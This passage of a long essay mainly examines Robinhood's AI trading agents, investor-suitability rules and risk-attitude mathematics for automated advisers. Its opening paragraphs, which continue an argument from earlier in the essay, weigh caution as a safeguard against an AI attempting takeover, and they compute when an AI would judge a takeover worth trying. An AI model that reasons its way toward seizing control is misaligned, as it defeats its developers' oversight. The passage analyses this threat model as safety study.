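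A defender can reply that caution is a much simpler target than good values. People disagree about what is right in many situations, but once a developer has chosen a utility function, every lottery has a correct answer, which makes training and testing easier. The target also doesn't need to be precise, since any utility curve that flattens early enough would favour cooperation in the example. This is a good reply to the claim that the two tasks are equally hard, but it doesn't remove the doubt about extreme stakes. The caution that today's models show on their own is also far too weak to help. Giving up 8% to 24% of a $10 million gamble is roughly what a square-root or logarithmic utility could produce, or a little more, and neither function has an upper limit.

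The safeguard also depends on the reward for cooperating being secure. If the AI in the example believed its developers were only 50% likely to keep their promise, cooperating would be worth 0.45 to it, and a 45% chance of a successful takeover would be enough to tempt it.

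## Robinhood's trading agents and the duty to suit the client

Small investors can now hand money to agents built on language models. On 29 September 2026, the US brokerage Robinhood announced Robinhood Agents, an app feature that lets an AI agent research the market, build a strategy and trade for a customer around the clock. Customers who use it face the same problem as Kate, with their savings at stake.

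### What the customer sets

Robinhood (2026) describes a setup in which a customer names the agent, opens a separate account for it and chooses a model. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, describes a demonstration for Fortune in which the choices were OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The customer then types instructions in plain English, as narrow as "Buy $200 of Ford stock" or as broad as a whole strategy. A planned feature called Loops will repeat an instruction, for example by checking the market every morning and trading if certain conditions hold. Roberts reported that all of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers would have access that week, but the company said only that the agents were "coming soon to eligible U.S. customers".

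| Control | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate account | The agent can trade only with the money in that account | Some options strategies can lose more than the original investment |
| Trade approvals, on by default | The customer reviews each trade first | The customer can turn approvals off at any time |
| Trade-size limit | Caps how much the agent can trade at a time | Many small losses can still add up |

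The warning about options appears on the product page, Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*. PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026) points out that the customer still bears the loss if the agent makes a bad trade with approvals off.

The setup steps include no question about risk tolerance or how long the customer plans to invest, though she can mention both in her instructions. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, which covered employees who tested the agent before its release, lists the data sent to the model's provider. The list includes balances, holdings, past orders and watchlists, but not age, income or attitude to risk. The agent also stored the tester's holdings and earlier conversations, so it could have inferred the tester's attitude to risk from those.

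Without such evidence, the agent uses its model's default attitude to risk. These defaults differed between models in the benchmark of even-chance gambles, so a customer who picks a model for its price may also be picking an attitude to risk. GPT-6 Luna, for example, is free until the end of the year.

### Thirteen questions for the SEC

Robinhood had already opened its platform in May to agents that customers bring from elsewhere. By late September, more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for these agents, which were using Robinhood's tools almost 30 million times a day, or about 200 times per account. Many of those uses were probably look-ups rather than trades. When it launched the service, Robinhood (2026) said it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit these AI agents".

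Such disclaimers worried some members of Congress. On 23 June, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five colleagues sent 13 questions to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US regulator of investment markets. They warned that a model without the proper context may misjudge an investor's risk tolerance, investment horizon or need for ready cash, but they did not ask how to measure risk tolerance. They asked whether a broker's duties change when a customer uses a third-party agent, when an agent's developer would have to register as an adviser, and whether the people who provide or control agents must act in the user's best interest. They also asked whether the SEC had required or recommended limits on funding, positions or order size.

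The lawmakers asked for answers by 31 July. The blog elmerdata.ai had found no public reply by 13 August, although its author notes that the SEC had spoken about AI in finance more generally. The letter predates Robinhood's built-in agents, which are harder for the company to describe as a third party's tool.

### When a firm must ask about risk

Several sets of rules require a firm to consider a client's attitude to risk, but only when it provides certain services.

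| Rule | When it applies | What the firm must consider |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation Best Interest (US brokers) | The broker recommends a trade, strategy or type of account to a retail customer | Risk tolerance, time horizon, finances and other parts of the customer's profile |
| Fiduciary duty (US investment advisers) | The adviser gives investment advice for pay | The client's objectives, based on a reasonable inquiry into her circumstances |
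| Suitability test (EU firms) | The firm gives investment advice or manages a portfolio | Ability to bear losses, risk tolerance and how long the client wants to invest |

An EU firm that only carries out a client's orders has a lighter duty, which is to check whether she has the knowledge and experience to understand the product. It can skip this check for simple products, such as ordinary listed shares, if the order was her idea.

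A customer who tells an agent to buy $200 of Ford stock has made the decision herself, so no rule in the table requires a check that Ford suits her. Robinhood applies the same reasoning to everything a connected agent does. Its *Agentic Trading overview* calls the account "self-directed" and tells customers that "all investment decisions are yours". Yet one of Robinhood's sample instructions is to build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain, and a customer who gives that instruction leaves the agent to choose the companies.

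To decide whether a broker has made a recommendation, US regulators look at the circumstances, such as whether a message amounts to a call to action and how closely the broker has tailored it to the customer. Roberts reports Robinhood's view that hosting agents is not financial advice and that using one is like asking the internet or a friend. The comparison is weak for an agent that can read a customer's holdings, choose a share and buy it without asking her.

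*Agents at the Gate* (LexBlog, 2026) says it is unclear whether an autonomous trading system gives investment advice. If it does, the adviser could be the developer, the platform or the firm that licenses the tool. The article says the SEC may answer these questions case by case through enforcement, and that the outcomes could be litigated for years. It discusses agents that customers connect themselves. For the built-in agent, the employee terms describe Robinhood as the provider of the tools, skills and interface around the model, which makes it harder for Robinhood to treat the agent as a third party. The same terms deny that the agent gives investment advice and make the tester "solely responsible" for deciding whether an investment is suitable.

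Robinhood also owns a registered investment adviser, which manages portfolios under the name Robinhood Strategies. A customer could get the same shares through either service, but only the adviser would clearly have a duty to make sure they suited her.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, added a section on AI agents to its 2026 oversight report. FINRA's *GenAI* confirms that existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. It warns that agents may exceed the authority a user meant to give them, and that a badly designed reward function could lead an agent to make decisions that harm investors. It suggests that firms consider human oversight, records of what agents do and limits on their actions. Ruppert, in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, lists trade execution among the uses that FINRA's member firms are beginning to explore, and adds that his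 observations create no new requirements. FINRA has not said what objective an agent should pursue for a cautious client.

### What "risk tolerance" measures

None of these rules defines risk tolerance as anything like a utility function or a risk function. The SEC's guide for new investors describes it as the ability and willingness to lose some or all of an investment in exchange for greater potential returns. Ability depends on a person's finances and willingness on her attitude, so a rich person may be able to bear large losses but have little willingness to risk them.

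A client's stated willingness to take risk also combines two kinds of caution that decision theorists separate. A client who ticks "moderate" may value extra money less the more she has, or she may be averse to risk itself (pure risk aversion). The rules don't require her choices to satisfy the independence axiom, so they give firms no reason to correct choices that fit the Allais pattern.

This vagueness does little harm when an adviser is choosing among five standard funds. It is more serious for an agent that trades every day, because the rules list risk tolerance and time horizon separately and don't say how to combine them. For some clients, which trades are suitable depends almost entirely on how the agent combines the two.

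### One year or ten

Suppose a client keeps $100 in a fund that gains $25 or loses $10 each year with equal probability, independently of other years. She takes out any gain and tops the stake up after a loss. She values every dollar equally and has r(p) = p². A single year scores

−10 + r(0.5) × 35 = −10 + 8.75 = −1.25

so her agent should keep her out of the fund. Over ten years with K good ones, her total is −100 + 35K. With this risk function, the score is the average of the worse of two independent tries. The average of the lower K is 4.12, so the ten years together score about −100 + 35 × 4.12, or $44, and the agent should invest.

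| Years judged together | Average total | Score | Chance of an overall loss | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.50 | −$1.25 | 50% | −$10 |
| 2 | $15.00 | $1.88 | 25% | −$20 |
| 5 | $37.50 | $15.97 | 19% | −$50 |
| 10 | $75.00 | $44.17 | 5% | −$100 |

An agent that judges each year separately will refuse to invest all ten times and earn her nothing, while one that judges the decade as a whole will earn her $75 on average. Both use the same risk function, so a designer who asks her only how cautious she is would not learn which agent to build. The second agent also has to keep to its plan. If it applied the rule each January to the years remaining, it would invest for nine years and withdraw before the tenth, because a single year scores below zero.

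Paul Samuelson would have objected to the ten-year reasoning. A colleague of his turned down a single bet but said he would accept a hundred of them. In 1963 Samuelson proved that this was inconsistent for anyone who maximises expected utility and would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could produce. Such a person would refuse the last bet whatever had happened before it, so she would also refuse the second-to-last, and so on back to the first. This is the same backward reasoning used by the sophisticated chooser who was offered one bet a day.

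Samuelson blamed his colleague's answer on a misunderstanding of the law of large numbers. Repeating a bet makes the average result per bet more predictable but the total less predictable. In the example, the standard deviation of the total rises from $17.50 for one year to about $55 for ten, and the worst case is ten times as bad.

The proof doesn't apply to the client with r(p) = p². It removes the last bet from a longer series because she would refuse that bet alone, and this step relies on independence. The proof also has little bearing on most EU investors, because few of them would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth. An investor with logarithmic utility of wealth would refuse a year in this fund only if she owned less than $16.67. An EU investor with the utility function −e^(−0.06x) would refuse it at any level of wealth, but she would also refuse an even chance of losing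 $12 or gaining a billion dollars. Samuelson's warning is still worth passing on to clients, since a longer horizon makes a loss less likely but possibly much larger.

Samuelson also proved, in 1969, that an EU investor should hold the same share of her wealth in stocks whatever her time horizon, if returns are independent from year to year and she would always risk the same proportion of her wealth on a given gamble, however rich she was. The time horizon on a broker's form therefore makes no difference in this standard model, but it reverses the advice for the client in the example.

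### Shares, insurance and long shots

The same reasoning can keep a rank-dependent client out of the stock market altogether. Suppose that shares beat cash by μ a year on average, with a standard deviation of σ, and that returns follow a bell curve and add up over T years. For a client who values every dollar equally and has r(p) = p², each dollar in shares scores

μT − σ√(T/π)

With μ at 5% and σ at 16%, this is positive only if T is more than about 3.3 years. On any shorter horizon she should hold no shares, because every dollar she invests lowers the score. An EU chooser with a smooth utility function and no other risks would always buy at least a few, because her penalty for risk shrinks with the square of the investment and is negligible when the investment is small. In 1990 the economists Uzi Segal and Avia Spivak named the rank-dependent kind of caution first-order risk aversion.

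Very short horizons produce absurd advice. An agent that ran every morning and looked only one day ahead would not buy shares for this client unless it expected them to beat cash by about 143 percentage points a year. Instructions that run on a schedule, such as Robinhood's planned Loops, therefore need a horizon longer than the time between runs.

The advice also depends on which of her risks the agent counts. Investing $1,000 in these shares for one year earns $50 more than cash on average and scores −$40 by itself. If her income for the year is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of $10,000, and is unrelated to the stock market, adding the shares raises her overall score by about $49. If her only other risk comes from savings in the same shares, adding more lowers her score by the same $40. An agent connected to Robinhood can read all of the customer's accounts there, but not her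 salary or a pension held elsewhere. Giving the agent a separate account protects the rest of her money, but could lead it to judge that account in isolation.

The same client would insure fully against the 10% chance of losing $1,000 in the earlier example at 15 cents per dollar of cover. An EU chooser with smoothly diminishing marginal utility would buy only partial cover at that price, because it is above the average loss of 10 cents per dollar.

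Real customers can be even more cautious. Justin Sydnor reported in 2010 that homeowners typically paid about $100 a year to cut their deductible, the part of a claim they pay themselves, from $1,000 to $500. Fewer than 5% made a claim in a year. Even at a 5% claim rate, a client with r(p) = p² would pay no more than $49 for the same cut.

Whether rank-dependent clients like long shots depends on the shape of their weighting function. A share that costs $100 might have a 1% chance of being worth $8,000 and otherwise be worthless, which makes it worth $80 on average. If clients value money at face value, one with r(p) = p² would value the share at 80 cents. One with the inverse-S weighting function that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 would give the 1% chance a weight of about 5.5% and value the share at about $442. Nicholas Barberis and Ming Huang showed in 2008 that investors who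 overweight small chances can push up the price of such shares until they earn poor returns on average.

Some evidence suggests that people invest as this predicts. In a 2021 paper, Stephen Dimmock and three co-authors measured probability weighting in a representative survey of Americans. People with stronger inverse-S weighting were more likely either to avoid shares or to hold individual ones, and the shares they picked were more like lottery tickets.

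A narrow horizon can also make an agent too bold, rather than too cautious, when it evaluates long shots. Suppose the agent for the client with inverse-S weighting considers one of these shares each month, always at $100, and the shares are independent of each other. If the agent evaluates each share separately, every one seems worth more than its price, so it buys 120 of them over ten years for $12,000. But the same weighting function values the 120 shares together at only about $10,000, so the agent should buy none.

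### Research on automated advice

Human advisers are a poor model for software meant to follow a client's attitude to risk. In a 2017 study of Canadian households, Stephen Foerster and three co-authors found that the identity of a client's adviser explained much more about how risky her portfolio was than her risk tolerance, age and investment horizon did. Advisers also tended to invest their clients' money much as they invested their own. Software that asked clients about risk and acted on the answers might follow their attitudes more closely than many human advisers do.

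Some studies support correction. In 2019, Francesco D'Acunto, Nagpurnanand Prabhala and Alberto Rossi examined a portfolio-rebalancing tool offered by an Indian brokerage. Clients who had held shares in only a few companies became better diversified, and their returns rose while volatility fell. Clients who were already well diversified gained little. The tool also reduced common habits such as buying shares because they had recently risen. Most of these clients would probably welcome the change, since diversification lowers risk without necessarily lowering the average return, but someone who wanted a small chance of a very large gain might not.

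Agostino Capponi, Sveinn Ólafsson and Thaleia Zariphopoulou analysed the trade-off in a mathematical model published in 2022. Their automated adviser updates its estimate of the client's risk aversion each time the two communicate. Frequent contact keeps the estimate current but also lets passing moods affect it, such as fear after a fall in the market. In the model, the portfolio earns more return for a given amount of volatility if the adviser resists the client's urge to sell in a downturn, when shares offer a better return for their risk. However, the client may judge performance by a different standard.

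The time horizon an adviser uses to present returns can change how a client chooses to invest. In a 1999 study, Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler showed university employees the range of results from shares and bonds and asked how they would invest their retirement savings. Those who saw one-year results put about 40% in shares, while those who saw thirty-year results put in about 90%. The choices were hypothetical, but the gap is large enough to take seriously. It fits the two-horizon example, though it could also mean that people choose whichever asset looks better on a chart.

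None of these researchers fitted a rank-dependent rule to each client and compared the results of following it with those of overriding it. Their findings support correcting poor diversification and panic more clearly than they support correcting pure risk aversion.

### Agents that misjudge the gamble

An agent with the right risk function can still fail its client if it misjudges the risks. Xue (2026), in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, tested language models in TradeArena, a trading simulator that models fees, delays and partly filled orders. A separate layer of software checks each decision and can reduce the trade or block it before an order goes out.

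In one experiment, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro divided money among 51 US shares once an hour for 40 trading hours. Their explanations made sense for each company separately, but this reasoning led them to take large positions in shares that tend to rise and fall together, which the risk layer had to cut back. Xue calls this a correlation blind spot. Forty hours is far too short to judge returns, and Robinhood offers newer models that may do better.

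The blind spot could easily reverse a decision. Suppose an agent holds ten stocks in equal amounts, each with a standard deviation of 30% a year, and expects them to beat cash by 8% over the year. If the stocks' returns were independent, the portfolio's standard deviation would be 9.5%, and it would score +2.6% for a client with r(p) = p² who valued every dollar equally. If each pair has a correlation of 0.6, the standard deviation is 24% and the score is −5.5%, so the agent would be buying a portfolio that is worse than cash under the client's own rule.

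Xue tested five models from different companies, giving them accurate reports about their risks, placebo reports or no reports. Accurate reports improved some models' calibration and other models' returns, but in some cases a model earned more over a short period with placebo reports or none. The risk layer in these tests enforces fixed limits on positions and turnover rather than limits based on a particular client's attitude to risk. The results support a hard limit outside the model, but they don't show whether a model can invest as a cautious person would want.

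### Copying, correcting or asking

The case for copying the client's attitude to risk is that the money is hers and that, under both US and EU rules, an adviser should fit her risk tolerance rather than try to change it. If she wants full insurance or no shares for a year, her request can reflect a coherent attitude, such as the one described by r(p) = p². But an agent that has learned her attitude from single decisions can't copy it faithfully until it knows which decisions she considers together. If it applies her weighting function one month at a time, it could fill her account with long shots that she would reject as a group.

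It is easy to defend an agent that corrects a client's factual mistake. If she doesn't realise that her ten shares move together, she has misjudged the risk, and telling her so doesn't interfere with her attitude to risk. If she understands the risks and still prefers safety, a higher average return may not be an improvement by her standards, and overriding her for her own good would be paternalistic. The agent may also be wrong to think she is too cautious. She might refuse to buy shares because she needs the money in two years.

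Asking her to choose a horizon and a loss limit avoids much of this guesswork. The questions are easier than a series of lotteries, and she may already know when she needs the money and how much she can afford to lose. However, a loss limit can have side effects. Suppose that in the ten-year example the agent must stop whenever one more bad year would take her total loss above $30:

| Ten-year plan | Worst case | Chance of an overall loss | Average total | Score with r(p) = p² |
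|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | −$100 | 5% | $75 | $44 |
| Losses limited to $30 | −$30 | 18% | $67 | $32 |

The limit more than triples her chance of ending with a loss, because a few bad years at the start take her out of the fund before she can recover. With this risk function she would prefer no limit. Someone who needs the other $70 for rent should still accept the limit. Before she decides, the agent should show her both rows, with results for one year as well as ten, since Benartzi and Thaler's subjects answered very differently depending on which they saw.

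Robinhood's customers can already roughly limit their losses by putting only what they can afford to lose in the agent's account and avoiding margin loans and the riskier options strategies. They would have to write their investment horizon into the agent's instructions themselves.
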